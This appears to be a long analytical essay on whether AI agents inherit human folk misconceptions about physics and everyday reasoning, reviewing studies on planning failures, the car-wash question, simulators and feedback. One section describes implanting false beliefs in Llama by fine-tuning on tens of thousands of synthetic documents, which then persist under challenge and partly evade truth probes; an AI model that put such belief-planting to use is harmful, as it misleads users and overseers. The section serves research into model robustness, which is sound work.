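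Researchers could still use vintage models to test for folk misconceptions directly. Talkie's training text should include Newton's laws but not the curved-tube studies of the 1980s or the Force Concept Inventory. If modern models get the tube puzzle right only because their training text discusses it, Talkie should choose the curved path more often than its twin. Both models would also need to answer simpler questions about motion, to check whether Talkie's errors came from a general weakness in physics. No one seems to have published such a comparison.

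### Testing for belief in outdated science

The closest published test concerns the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. In *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, De Bernardis (2026) trained a small model of 110 million parameters on general books filtered to remove modern astronomy, then trained a second version further on Ptolemy, Aristotle and other astronomical writing from before Copernicus. Both versions completed sentences, including one about why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, and another model judged what the completions implied.

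With old astronomy in its training material, the small model produced fewer clearly Earth-centred completions (1.9 percent, down from 3.3) and more ambiguous ones (55 percent, up from 41). It had picked up the hedging style of medieval scholars, using more phrases such as "it would seem". However, nearly all of its completions were only partly coherent, so the model may have been too weak to describe the heavens consistently.

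De Bernardis then gave the same further training to Qwen2.5-7B, a much more capable model that had already been trained on modern text. Its Earth-centred completions rose from 8 to 16 percent. Completions with premodern explanations, such as celestial spheres, rose from about a third to 65 percent. The Earth-centred share of these premodern completions stayed at about 24 percent. De Bernardis concludes that the training mainly changed the model's style of explanation, and that the rise in Earth-centred completions followed from that. In one completion, the retrained model wrote in the style of an old treatise but still attributed the Sun's yearly path to the Earth's motion.

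This conclusion probably understates the change. Sun-centred completions fell from 21 to 3 percent overall, and from 13 to 2 percent among the premodern completions. Training on old astronomy rarely made Qwen assert the old belief, but made it much less likely to state the correct one. The prompts were also in an antiquated style, which invites imitation. Even before the extra training, Qwen sometimes continued them with spheres turning round the Earth. Showing that the belief itself had changed would require plain modern questions and tasks whose answers depend on which body moves.

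A broader test would cover many abandoned ideas. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) includes instructions for generating 120 statements that are false today but that Charles Darwin would have believed in about 1882. The instructions separate these from statements people already knew were false then, which would help show whether a model holds period beliefs or tends to accept anything. But one of their examples is phlogiston, a substance once thought to be released by burning, and chemists had abandoned that idea decades before 1882. Anyone who uses such a list on a vintage model should check each statement against books of the period.

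### Implanting a false belief

Researchers can also train a finished model further on text that contains the error. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) did this with 24 false claims, usually implanting one at a time in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, the researchers wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. A language model then used the description to write tens of thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages. The researchers trained Llama on 40,000 of these, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

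One claim was that cakes usually bake at 450 degrees Fahrenheit, when the normal temperature is about 350. To test whether Llama had only learned to repeat the sentence or whether the claim also affected its other answers, Slocum and colleagues asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. They also told it that its training had included something false, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns.

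Most of the implanted claims passed these tests. They influenced Llama's work on related tasks, and it usually defended them when challenged. Telling a model in its prompt that a claim was true also affected its work, but it tended to give up the claim under pressure. Longer reasoning made little difference to implanted beliefs in a second model, Qwen3-32B. Its reasoning about the baking temperature mentioned that 350 degrees was common advice, but its final answer was still 450.

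Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were harder to implant. One was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The trained model used this false law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text that stated it. Similarly, some students know the science but still reason from an intuition that contradicts it.

Slocum and colleagues also used probes to check how the models represented the claims. An ordinary truth probe classified most of the implanted claims as true, except the most absurd ones. A stricter probe, fitted partly on implanted claims, still separated most of them from real facts, though not the most plausible ones. The researchers point out that this doesn't prove disbelief, because the invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected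 that difference.

These experiments show that text can give a model a false belief that affects what it does, but not that ordinary text has done so. The experiments used thousands of documents that stated each claim and gave reasons for it, whereas writers seldom state a tacit error. Current models have also learned Newton's laws well, so the straight-down belief might be as hard to implant firmly as the false law of gravity.

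A more relevant experiment would use documents that assume the error without stating it. Researchers could write thousands of stories and delivery reports in which packages dropped from moving aircraft land directly below the release point, and a matching set in which they land further ahead. They would train one copy of a model on each set and ask both copies about situations that appear in neither set, such as a cyclist dropping a bottle. If only the first copy predicted that the bottle would fall straight down, the unstated assumption must have caused the error. Varying the proportion of wrong documents would show how much of the text must be wrong to cause the error.

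### What learning from video adds

Garrido and colleagues trained their model, V-JEPA, on video instead of changing the content of training text. It learns by predicting hidden parts of videos. Its predictions are compressed descriptions of the scene, which it also learns to produce, rather than individual pixels. The researchers tested it on pairs of videos in which one showed something impossible, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never reappearing. They counted V-JEPA as correct if the impossible video departed further from its predictions than the other video did.

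V-JEPA was right for 98 percent of pairs on one set of videos, 66 percent on a second and 62 percent on a third. Two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. A smaller version of V-JEPA scored above 70 percent on every property the researchers considered, even when trained on only 128 hours of unique video.

The language models' failure is a knowledge gap, not an inherited misconception. People do not believe that balls vanish behind screens, so the models had no such error to copy. If they had absorbed people's expectations and applied them to the videos, they would have done well. A consistent false expectation would have pushed their scores well below 50 percent, because they would have kept choosing the wrong video. Reporting bias may partly explain the failure, since people rarely write that a ball still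 exists when they can't see it. The models may also have learned that it does but failed to identify what happened in the videos, as Ballout and colleagues' probes suggest can happen.

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of video, because the models also differed in design, size and how they were tested. The language models had to say which video was impossible, while V-JEPA only had to make a larger prediction error on the impossible one. How a model learns from video matters too, since VideoMAEv2, which learned by predicting pixels, also scored close to chance. V-JEPA did no better than an untrained network on some properties, including whether objects collide realistically. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) argues that video alone may not be enough.

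These tests also leave out the situations in which people go wrong. Videos of falling objects show where the objects land regardless of what the person filming believes, so a model that learns from them has evidence that written descriptions often lack. That might protect it from the straight-down belief, but V-JEPA's results support this only weakly. V-JEPA scored 62 percent on scenes about inertia, which people misjudge in the dropped-package problem, compared with 54 percent for untrained networks.

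## Following a wrong belief into an agent's plan

An agent may still be safe even if its model has inherited a folk misconception. The misconception does harm only if the agent's plan depends on it, the error changes what the agent does, nothing corrects the error in time, and the outcome is bad.

### From belief to cost

Because all four conditions have to hold, they multiply:

expected cost per task = P(the plan depends on the belief) × P(the error changes the action) × P(nothing corrects it in time) × average cost of the outcome

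Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. In this example, which uses made-up numbers, a delivery agent expects packages to fall straight down. In 20 percent of deliveries, the drone releases the package while moving, so the plan depends on the belief. In half of those, the agent chooses the release point itself, and in the other half it calls a program that calculates the point correctly. A supervisor notices and fixes nine out of ten bad plans. The rest cost $200 each on average.

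0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × $200 = $2 per delivery

Over 10,000 deliveries, that comes to 100 misplaced packages and $20,000. If the company made every drone hover before releasing its package, the first term would be zero, and the misconception would cost nothing no matter how firmly the model held it. If the company removed the supervisor instead, the cost would rise to $20 per delivery.

The terms can also affect one another. If the supervisor shared the straight-down belief and so caught only two bad plans in ten, the cost would be $16 per delivery, close to the cost with no supervisor.

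### Two errors about motion

How much an error changes the outcome depends on the physical situation. Ignoring air resistance, a package dropped from height h falls for √(2h/g) seconds, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared, and keeps the drone's horizontal speed v as it falls. An agent that releases it directly above the target therefore misses by v√(2h/g). From a height of 20 metres, the miss is about 20 metres if the drone is flying at 10 metres per second, and about 4 metres if it is flying at 2 metres per second.

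Another common folk belief is that motion needs a force, so a moving object should stop as soon as nothing pushes it. Suppose a robot pushes a block across a floor until it is moving at 1 metre per second, then lets go. If the friction coefficient is 0.4, friction slows the block by 0.4 × 9.8, or 3.9, metres per second every second. The block slides v²/(2 × 0.4 × 9.8) metres, or 13 centimetres, and stops after a quarter of a second. The folk belief is wrong, but a robot that relied on it would misplace the block by only 13 centimetres. A robot that applied Newton's first law but ignored friction would do much worse, because it would predict that the block keeps going.

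The table compares these cases with others in which the same two beliefs work better or worse. The coefficients for ice and wheels are approximate.

| Folk belief | Situation | What happens | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped objects fall straight down | A drone hovers at 20 m | The package lands directly below | None |
| | A robot arm moving at 0.2 m/s drops a part from 10 cm | The part lands slightly ahead | 3 cm |
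| | A drone flies at 10 m/s, 20 m up | The package lands far ahead | 20 m |
| Motion needs a force | A block slides on a floor at 1 m/s (0.4) | It stops almost at once | 13 cm |
| | The same block slides on ice (0.03) | It slides on | 1.7 m |
| | A trolley rolls at 1 m/s (0.01) | It rolls on | 5.1 m |

People formed these beliefs from experience with rough floors, short drops and slow movement, where the beliefs work well enough. They fail in other conditions, such as fast flight or ice. A kitchen robot and a delivery drone could run on the same model and share its misconception, but only the drone would cause trouble. Overestimating how rational people are probably works similarly, doing little harm when an agent predicts which of two identical items a shopper will buy but more in a long negotiation.

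A tester therefore has to try the agent at the speeds and on the surfaces it will encounter in use. Most published planning tests use ordinary household tasks, where folk physics works well.

### Failures in a simulated kitchen

In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested whether language models could write workable plans for cooking. They built a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects, drawn from recipes on wikiHow and Instructables. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can do it, and effects on the kitchen. For example, the agent needs empty hands to grab an object, and afterwards it is holding that object. A program goes through each plan line by line, checks the preconditions and tracks each object's location and state.

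The program checks for two kinds of failure. An immediate failure breaks a precondition, as when the agent tries to chop a lettuce that is still in the fridge. A latent failure breaks no precondition, so every step seems to work, but the result is unsafe or spoilt. For example, the agent might cut raw chicken on a board and then contaminate a salad by preparing it on the same unwashed board. Lu and colleagues call a latent failure irreversible if no later step can repair it. Contaminating the salad is irreversible, but forgetting to salt soup is not, because the cook can add salt later.

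Six models planned 100 dishes, which took an average of 27 actions each. Each model received a full description of the kitchen and its rules, and wrote the whole plan without seeing the results of any step. The table shows the percentage of plans with at least one failure of each type.

| Model | Any failure | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83% | 66% | 32% | 20% |
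| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 74% | 56% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 85% | 29% | 28% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99% | 96% | 48% | 36% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 99% | 46% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99% | 52% | 45% |

The best model wrote 17 clean plans out of 100. These results probably understate what the models can do, because GPT-5.4 ran at a low reasoning setting and at least two of the others had reasoning turned off. A single mistake also spoils a whole plan, so a model that got each of 27 steps right 95 percent of the time, with errors independent between steps, would write a clean plan only about a quarter of the time.

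Lu and colleagues sorted the immediate failures into four groups. Plans in the largest group ignored the limits of the agent's body, such as grabbing an egg while holding a bowl or slicing a lemon without first picking up the knife. Plans in the second group didn't match the state of the kitchen, such as opening a fridge that was already open or pouring from an empty container. Some plans used objects in impossible ways, such as chopping a liquid, and a few referred to objects that did not exist.

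Latent failures fell into three groups. Most involved something that spreads by contact, like the bacteria on the cutting board. Others skipped steps that recipes usually leave unstated, such as washing a dirty egg before cracking it. In the rest, the agent finished the dish but left the oven on or the fridge open. In one of GPT-5.4's plans, the agent handled raw bacon and then bread without washing its hands, and also left the stove on.

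Latent failures are more worrying than immediate ones because the usual safeguard, feedback after each step, doesn't catch them. When GPT-5.4 received this feedback, its immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan, but its latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The feedback contained no sign of the latent failures, and replanning added steps in which more could go wrong.

The researchers attribute most latent failures to an inability to track how states spread from one object to another, but their own results make this doubtful. Instructing GPT-5.4 to track the kitchen's state cut its immediate failures to 0.69 per plan but left its latent failures at 1.13. Instructing it to check for hazards halved the latent failures, to 0.55. GPT-5.4 may therefore have been able to track the bacteria but not done so until the prompt brought up hazards. However, the researchers' full prompt named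 several of the hazards, including the shared cutting board, so it may also have supplied some of the answer.

### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away spread across social media. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) recounts that all four chatbots in the original post recommended walking, which would leave the car behind, and that only five of 53 models in a follow-up test answered correctly every time.

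*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) expands this into a test of 100 questions in 20 categories, each built around a particular trap. The car-wash category, which Tang calls implicit physical constraints, includes a question about whether someone whose boat needs repairs should walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore. Eight models averaged 40 percent on this category, tied for the lowest of the 20 categories. Two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, got none of these questions right, so the other six averaged 53 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 73 percent.

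The category scores are imprecise because each model's score rests on about 15 answers. Each category has five questions, and although Tang describes ten runs per question, the totals of 300 answers per model fit only three runs. Tang also tested no people, and assumed that they would find the questions trivial.

A model may answer the car-wash question correctly without accounting for where the car has to be, by defaulting to driving because it seems the safer recommendation. To test this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement. For example, someone has to choose how to transport a couch in one version and a lamp in the other. A model that accounts for the requirement should change its answer. The table shows how often people and some of the ten models chose the action the requirement calls for.

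| Who answered | Requirement applies | Requirement removed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but it also followed some that no longer applied. All ten models made this second mistake more often than the first. Scores in the first column were generally high, except on requirements that an object be present, as at the car wash. GPT-5.4 chose correctly on only 47 percent of those. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models recommended driving 46 percent of the time on average.

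The researchers also varied the distance for seven open models. Six recommended walking to a car wash 100 metres away and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Their preference for walking declined with distance in much the same way when the destination was a coffee shop. At every distance, the models were somewhat more likely to recommend driving when the car was needed, but that need didn't decide the answer the way it would for a person.

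People rarely make this mistake, so inheritance can't explain it. The models seem to have learned that people should walk short distances, which is good advice in nearly every other case. *BrainBench* gives a similar diagnosis, that models have learned the car has to be present but fail to use that fact.

Two studies of prompts support this. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the model had to write down the situation and the task before answering. In one set of 20 trials, it answered correctly all 17 times it described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and incorrectly the three times it described the task as getting the person there. The prompt added no information about cars. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that this method, used alone, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a perfect score over 100 trials. Inside two longer prompts like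 those in commercial products, the same instructions produced 0 and 6 correct answers out of 20. Agents usually run on long prompts, so a model that answers a short question correctly may still get it wrong when working as an agent.

### When the right belief doesn't change the plan

A model can also state the relevant fact and then plan as if it were false. Wu and colleagues gave models 1,145 everyday tasks that were impossible as described, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the problem and declined to plan around it in 55 percent of the tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so in 46 percent. These rates don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept rewriting the tasks until a strong model failed them.

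In another 14 percent of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 pointed out the problem and then produced the plan anyway. GPT-5.5 did this in 22 percent and GLM-5.1, a Chinese open model, in 44 percent. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 went along with 86 percent of the tasks where it noticed the problem, but that figure excludes tasks where it noticed the problem and refused. Including them lowers the rate to about 56 percent.

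When the researchers asked four models about the relevant fact on its own, the models answered soundly more than 90 percent of the time. But the researchers asked only about tasks in which the model had already mentioned the problem, so the high rate is unsurprising. They did not ask about the tasks in which the model had noticed nothing, which made up 31 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's answers. Some of those failures could come from missing knowledge or even a false belief.

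### Newer models and a real car

Nobody seems to have published *SIMMER* or *BrainBench* scores for the strongest models of late 2026. The nearest substitute is SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning about space, time and social situations, with some trick questions. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the test's creators gave some of the questions to nine people to set a human baseline of 84 percent. SimpleBench lists OpenAI's o1-preview at 41.7 percent, and by November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro led with 76.4 percent. Doroshenko recorded 81.9 percent for Claude Fable in June 2026, and Tabbit gives 86.6 percent for Claude Fable 5.1.

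The best models have therefore caught up with this small group of people on short questions. So they would probably also do better on the car-wash question, although a good score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of how well a model would handle a plan with 27 steps.

In September 2026, for *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler gave language models control of the steering, accelerator and brakes of a Toyota Corolla on a course marked with cones. Each model had up to three attempts in one continuous chat, so it could learn from earlier ones. GPT-6 Astra got 49 percent of the way on its first attempt and finished on its second. Claude Fable 5.1 got 9, 10 and 45 percent of the way in its three attempts. According to Hi-News.ru's *Впервые нейросети посадили за руль настоящего автомобиля. Доехала только одна* (2026), the other two models, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did not finish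 either.

GPT-6 Astra took 5 minutes and 22 seconds to drive 135 metres, an average of about 1.5 kilometres per hour. A car that slow stops almost as soon as the brakes engage, so a wrong idea about momentum would hardly affect the result. The progress scores also don't distinguish between misjudging the car's motion, misreading the camera picture and timing commands badly. The experiment shows that steering a car round cones is still hard for most of these models, but it provides almost no evidence about folk physics.

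### Sorting the failures

The table groups the failures described so far by whether people make them too.

| Failure | Example | Do people make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the agent's body | Grabbing an egg with full hands | No |
| Losing track of state | Opening an open fridge | Rarely |
| Giving a habitual answer | Walking to the car wash | Rarely |
| Overlooking a hidden hazard | Using the same board for chicken and salad | Yes, usually through carelessness |
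| Following a folk theory | Releasing a package directly above the target | Yes, because they believe it |

Two of the 20 categories in *BrainBench* come close to testing folk misconceptions. The models scored an average of 73 percent in the category on naive physics errors and 95 percent in the one on people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth. By a rough count from Tang's category scores, these two categories account for about 5 percent of all the models' wrong answers. The share rises to 19 percent if we include three more categories that involve mental shortcuts people share, namely stereotyped assumptions, counting illusions and misleading framing.

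In *SIMMER*, about three quarters of the six models' failures were immediate, and none of the four groups of immediate failures matches a human misconception. The rest were latent. People also reuse dirty cutting boards and leave ovens on, but usually because they forget. A cook who believes that a board is clean if it looks clean would write the same plan as one who forgot to wash it, and *SIMMER* does not distinguish between them. Inherited misconceptions therefore account for at most a quarter of the failures, and probably much less.

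The failures involving the agent's body don't quite fit this scheme. A person can pick up an egg with one hand while holding a bowl in the other, but the simulated agent can hold only one object at a time, and each model's prompt included that rule. The models learned from recipes written by people with two hands, so they may have absorbed an assumption that is true of people and applied it to an agent with a different body. Such an assumption could come from human text, as a misconception does, even though the people who wrote the text were right.

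The wider research on robots gives a similar impression. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reviews studies of models that plan for robots and reports physically impossible actions, plans that loop, misjudged 3D distances, and poor tool use. Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change a robot's plan. The survey attributes these failures mainly to models' lack of physical experience and to planning one step at a time with no mechanism for correcting earlier mistakes. These causes explain why a model would lack knowledge or lose track of the current state.

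Song and colleagues do describe models inheriting human errors in a separate section on cognitive biases such as anchoring, where early information influences a judgement too much. They name human errors in the training text as one cause of these biases, along with model design and the preferences of the people who rate the models' answers. So far, then, researchers have connected inherited errors more with agents' judgements than with how agents handle objects.

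### Why inheritance may be a minor cause

On the evidence above, a developer who wants a more reliable agent would do best to start with state-tracking errors and habitual answers. These are the failures that appear in plans, and most of them don't resemble human errors. A human misconception would also have to persist through every step from belief to action to do harm. Folk theories work well in the ordinary conditions where most household and office agents operate, so a model that held one would often still choose the right action.

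Models are also improving quickly on everyday reasoning. The best ones can do difficult physics when they recognise a question as physics, and an agent that uses a program to calculate where an object will land gets the right answer even if its own guess would have been wrong. If the main problem is that models don't use what they know, better reasoning should reduce both inherited errors and other failures.

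### Why current tests may miss it

The strongest reason for doubt is that Tang picked questions that any adult should answer correctly within seconds. A folk misconception is by definition something many adults get wrong, so this rule excludes nearly all of them. The rule is also hard to reconcile with a category of questions about folk physics. Either those questions are easy for people and don't test a common misconception, or they break the rule.

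Li and colleagues' question pairs have the same limitation for a different reason. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four of five human raters agreed on the right action. Suppose they had considered a question about where to release a package from a moving drone. If about half of the raters believed the package would fall straight down, as in the experiments on people, too few would usually have agreed for the question to be kept. If nearly all of them believed it, the answer key would have been wrong, and a model with the same misconception would have been marked correct.

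GPT-5.4 drafted most of the rules for actions and objects in *SIMMER*'s simulated kitchen, and people then corrected them. If the model and the people shared a misconception about cooking, it could have become a rule, and plans that followed it would pass. The simulation records whether things are clean, cooked or switched on, but not how fast they are moving, so an agent could hold every folk belief about motion described so far and still get a perfect score.

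The two arguments are compatible because they apply to different tasks. In kitchen tasks and errands, inherited misconceptions probably cause only a small share of agents' failures. The tests described here offer little evidence either way about agents that work at high speed, on slippery surfaces or in long dealings with people, which are also the conditions where folk theories are most likely to be wrong.

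A direct test would have an agent drop packages from a simulated drone, with the correct landing point calculated from physics rather than judged by people. The tester would vary the drone's speed and keep its height at 20 metres. An agent that expected a straight fall would hit the target when the drone hovered, and its miss would grow by about 2 metres for every extra metre per second. An agent that mixed up directions or units would miss in a different pattern. An agent that overlooked the speed would miss in the same way as one with the misconception, so the agent should also have to record the drone's speed and the expected landing point before each release. If it recorded 10 metres per second and still expected the package to land directly below, it could not have overlooked the speed.

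## Catching and correcting wrong beliefs before an agent acts

A developer can stop a wrong belief from doing harm without removing it from the model. The easiest way is often to change the task, for example by having the drone hover before it releases a package. Adding a warning to the prompt is nearly as easy, and telling GPT-5.4 to check for hazards halved its latent failures in the simulated kitchen. But both work only for errors the developer has thought of. Letting the agent look things up helps a little against popular myths, but an agent is unlikely to search for a correction to an assumption it never states.

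### Handing the question to a physics engine

For a falling package, one line of arithmetic is enough, and an agent that can run code can do it in a moment. For messier situations, such as boxes that knock into each other, the agent can use a physics engine, a program that calculates how simulated objects move in small steps of time. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Mind's Eye*, connected one to a language model in four steps:

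1. A small language model turns the question into a file that describes the scene for MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine. If one ball is heavier than another, for example, the file gives them masses of 10 and 1.
2. MuJoCo runs the scene.
3. A program turns the result into a sentence, such as a hint that two baseballs take the same time to reach the ground.
4. The main language model reads the question and the hint, and answers.

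GPT-3 answered that the heavier of two baseballs would fall faster, which many people also believe. It gave the same answer when prompted to reason step by step, but answered correctly when given the hint.

The full test had 39 types of question about six kinds of scene, including falls, slopes and collisions. Without the physics engine, GPT-3 got 24 percent right, and 38 percent when the prompt included five solved examples. Adding the engine raised these scores to 52 and 84 percent. Computing time was negligible, since 100 simulations of a two-second collision took 0.67 seconds. Most of the effort went into the first step, for which the researchers trained the small model on 200,000 pairs of questions and scene files.

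When Liu and colleagues deliberately gave GPT-3 wrong simulation results, its scores fell back to 25 and 40 percent. They warn that a bad simulator is worse than none. Their averages don't show this, but GPT-3's scores were already low without a simulator, so they had little room to fall. The scores of a model that usually answers correctly would fall much further.

A misconception can also get into the simulation. An agent that ignores a package's forward speed may simulate a package that starts at rest, and the physics engine will correctly calculate that it falls straight down. Anyone reading the log would think the engine had confirmed the plan. The drone's software should therefore fill in the speed from its sensors instead of leaving that to the model.

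Mind's Eye ran one simulation per question, so the main model never had to decide what to test. *PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) left that decision to the model. The researchers built 105 simulated scenes and gave seven models 26 tools for actions such as pushing objects, reading their positions and letting time pass. In one task, the model has to roll spheres to find out which is hollow. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, scoring 66.7 percent with 20 turns but only 29.5 percent with 5. GPT-5.5 scored about 50 percent whatever the limit, and Claude Opus 4.7 about 40. The automatic marking was strict, and the researchers found that it had failed 150 answers that deserved to pass, about 5 percent of the total.

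Many of the failures came from poor experiments. DeepSeek R1 had to find the angle at which a block starts to slide, but it calculated an answer from the block's position without changing the angle of the ramp. Another model, Kimi, pushed two blocks equally hard, and the one that was supposed to have more friction travelled 40 times as far. Kimi wrote that this made no physical sense, but still answered that this block goes further. The scene file contained the wrong friction values, so Kimi's original prediction was right. A developer should therefore check a simulator on cases with known answers before giving it to an agent.

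The form in which an agent receives a simulation's result also matters. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) builds on evidence that language models reason better about events than about raw simulation data. So a message that the package landed 20 metres past the target is probably more useful to an agent than a long list of positions.

### Noticing that there is something to calculate

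A simulator helps only if the agent uses it, and an agent that assumes the package will fall straight down has no reason to calculate where it will land. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine models use an optional simulator. The tasks included crossing a grid without falling into a hole, pushing boxes onto marked squares and moving objects with a robot arm. At each step, the model could act or try an action in the simulator first. The simulator was an exact copy of the task, so inaccurate predictions can't explain the results.

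| Model | Tasks in which it used the simulator | Success without simulator | Success with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Nearly 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

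Only the two GPT-5 models did better with the simulator, and the gains were slight. Six models did worse. Requiring models to simulate before acting lowered the average results further. On separate questions about pictures, where the simulator was a video generator, most models rarely used it, and GPT-5 never did.

Reluctance to simulate was only part of the problem, since Llama 4 Maverick used the simulator in nearly every task and its performance fell the most. Qian and colleagues found that agents often repeated the same actions, kept replanning without making progress or misread the results. Agents that called the simulator more often also succeeded less, though this may be because agents made more calls on hard tasks. The study didn't test Claude or Gemini, and the models it did test date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

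On the picture questions, agents tended to use the simulator to confirm a single guess, which could reinforce a wrong one. The researchers suggest simulating several possibilities and comparing them. In the drone example, an agent could simulate releasing the package directly above the doorstep, 10 metres before it and 20 metres before it. It would find that 20 metres before was best, even if it had expected the best point to be directly above.

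*MindJourney* (2025) gave the model less choice by using a search procedure to generate imagined views of a scene from new positions, which raised accuracy on spatial questions for all four models. Qian and colleagues' agents did worse when forced to simulate, so the procedure probably also has to determine what to simulate and how to use the result. The drone's control software could calculate the landing point before every release and block any that would miss. This takes some engineering, and a developer who also believes that dropped objects fall straight down would see no need for it.

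### Acting, observing and replanning

An agent can also discover an error by watching what happens. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 400 works on how AI systems predict their surroundings. To stop small errors from building up, it recommends dividing long plans into short stretches that the agent can check, replanning often from real feedback, and taking some actions just to gather evidence.

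Suppose a robot moves a crate along an aisle in ten pushes, and its model predicts that the crate will stop as soon as the robot lets go. If the crate is moving at 1 metre per second at the end of each push, it slides another 13 centimetres on an ordinary floor. A robot that planned all ten pushes in advance would leave the crate 1.3 metres too far along. If it measured the crate's position after each push and adjusted the next one, the final error would be 13 centimetres, but it would have to pause after each push.

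Replanning corrects the crate's position but not the belief, so the robot still makes a 13-centimetre error on every push. To correct the belief, it has to compare its predictions with the results and notice that the crate always goes too far. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes a system that does this in puzzle games. The system stores its predictions about how the game works as a program. When a prediction fails, it stops the plan, collects related examples and repairs the program. A language model has no such program to edit, but an agent can keep a written note that crates slide 13 centimetres after a push.

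An agent can prevent the first error by gathering evidence before it acts. A robot on an unfamiliar floor might push the crate gently to see how far it slides. Each test takes time, so the agent has to choose what to test. In *Ask the World Before Acting*, Song and Cai (2026) score each of an agent's beliefs by adding up its importance to the task, its relevance to the next action, the time since the agent last checked it, and the agent's reported uncertainty about it. If the highest score passes a threshold, the agent spends a step checking that belief and then replans. In their experiments with GPT-4o mini, agents that did this ended up with more accurate beliefs about their surroundings.

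This method is less suited to folk misconceptions. The agent may be confident in a misconception, which lowers its score, and Song and Cai warn that models can be confidently wrong. The belief also has to be on the list, and their lists contain facts such as where an object is or whether something is locked. A tacit assumption about motion would be missing unless the developer added it.

### When feedback comes too late

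Observing the result of a mistake doesn't help if the first mistake does the damage. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an agent's early irreversible action can limit every later correction. Developers can often make the first mistake harmless, for example by having a drone drop sandbags in an empty field first. If they can't, the agent can ask a person before acting. This is slower, and it works only if that person doesn't share the misconception.

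Other outcomes take too long to appear. An agent advising farmers might assume that individual beetles get used to an insecticide, and recommend a short break from spraying so that the beetles lose their tolerance. It could take several seasons to find out that this was bad advice. In such cases, the developer has to test the agent against past records.

With people, the outcome may come quickly but be hard to interpret. If a buyer refuses an offer that the agent expected to succeed, the agent may have misjudged what the buyer wants, the customs of the market may have changed, or the buyer may have been in a bad mood. Chu and colleagues consider social settings the hardest for an agent revising its own model, because of this ambiguity and because ethics limits experiments on people. A single refusal is weak evidence that the agent overestimates people's rationality, but a few hundred recorded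 negotiations could show whether it does.

### Whether contrary evidence changes a model's predictions

Learning from feedback requires a model to change its predictions when observations contradict them. *InPhyRe Discovers* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) tested this with computer-generated videos of colliding blocks, balls and cylinders. The model first saw two or three example videos with their questions and answers. It was then shown the first frame of another video and asked what a collision would do to one of the objects, with four answers to choose from.

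Some sets of videos followed normal physics, and in others the researchers changed the rules. In one world, a moving object hits a stationary one of equal mass and carries on at the same speed instead of stopping. In another, red objects pass through other objects. A model that learned from the examples should do about as well in these worlds as in the normal one. The table shows the accuracy of the five commercial models, which were each given two examples.

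| Model | Normal collisions | Moving object keeps its speed | Red objects pass through others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74% | 5% | 7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 36% | 38% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92% | 71% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% | 17% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 52% | 48% | 25% |

Guessing would give 25 percent. GPT-4.1 mini scored 5 percent, so far below chance that it must have consistently output a wrong answer, probably the one that would be correct under normal physics.

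Some of the 13 open models did much better, and Qwen2-VL got more than 90 percent right in nearly all the altered worlds. But when the researchers removed the written answers and left only the example videos, almost every model's accuracy dropped sharply. When they kept the written answers but paired them with frames from random videos, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in 87 percent of cases. The models had learned mainly from the written answers and hardly at all from the videos.

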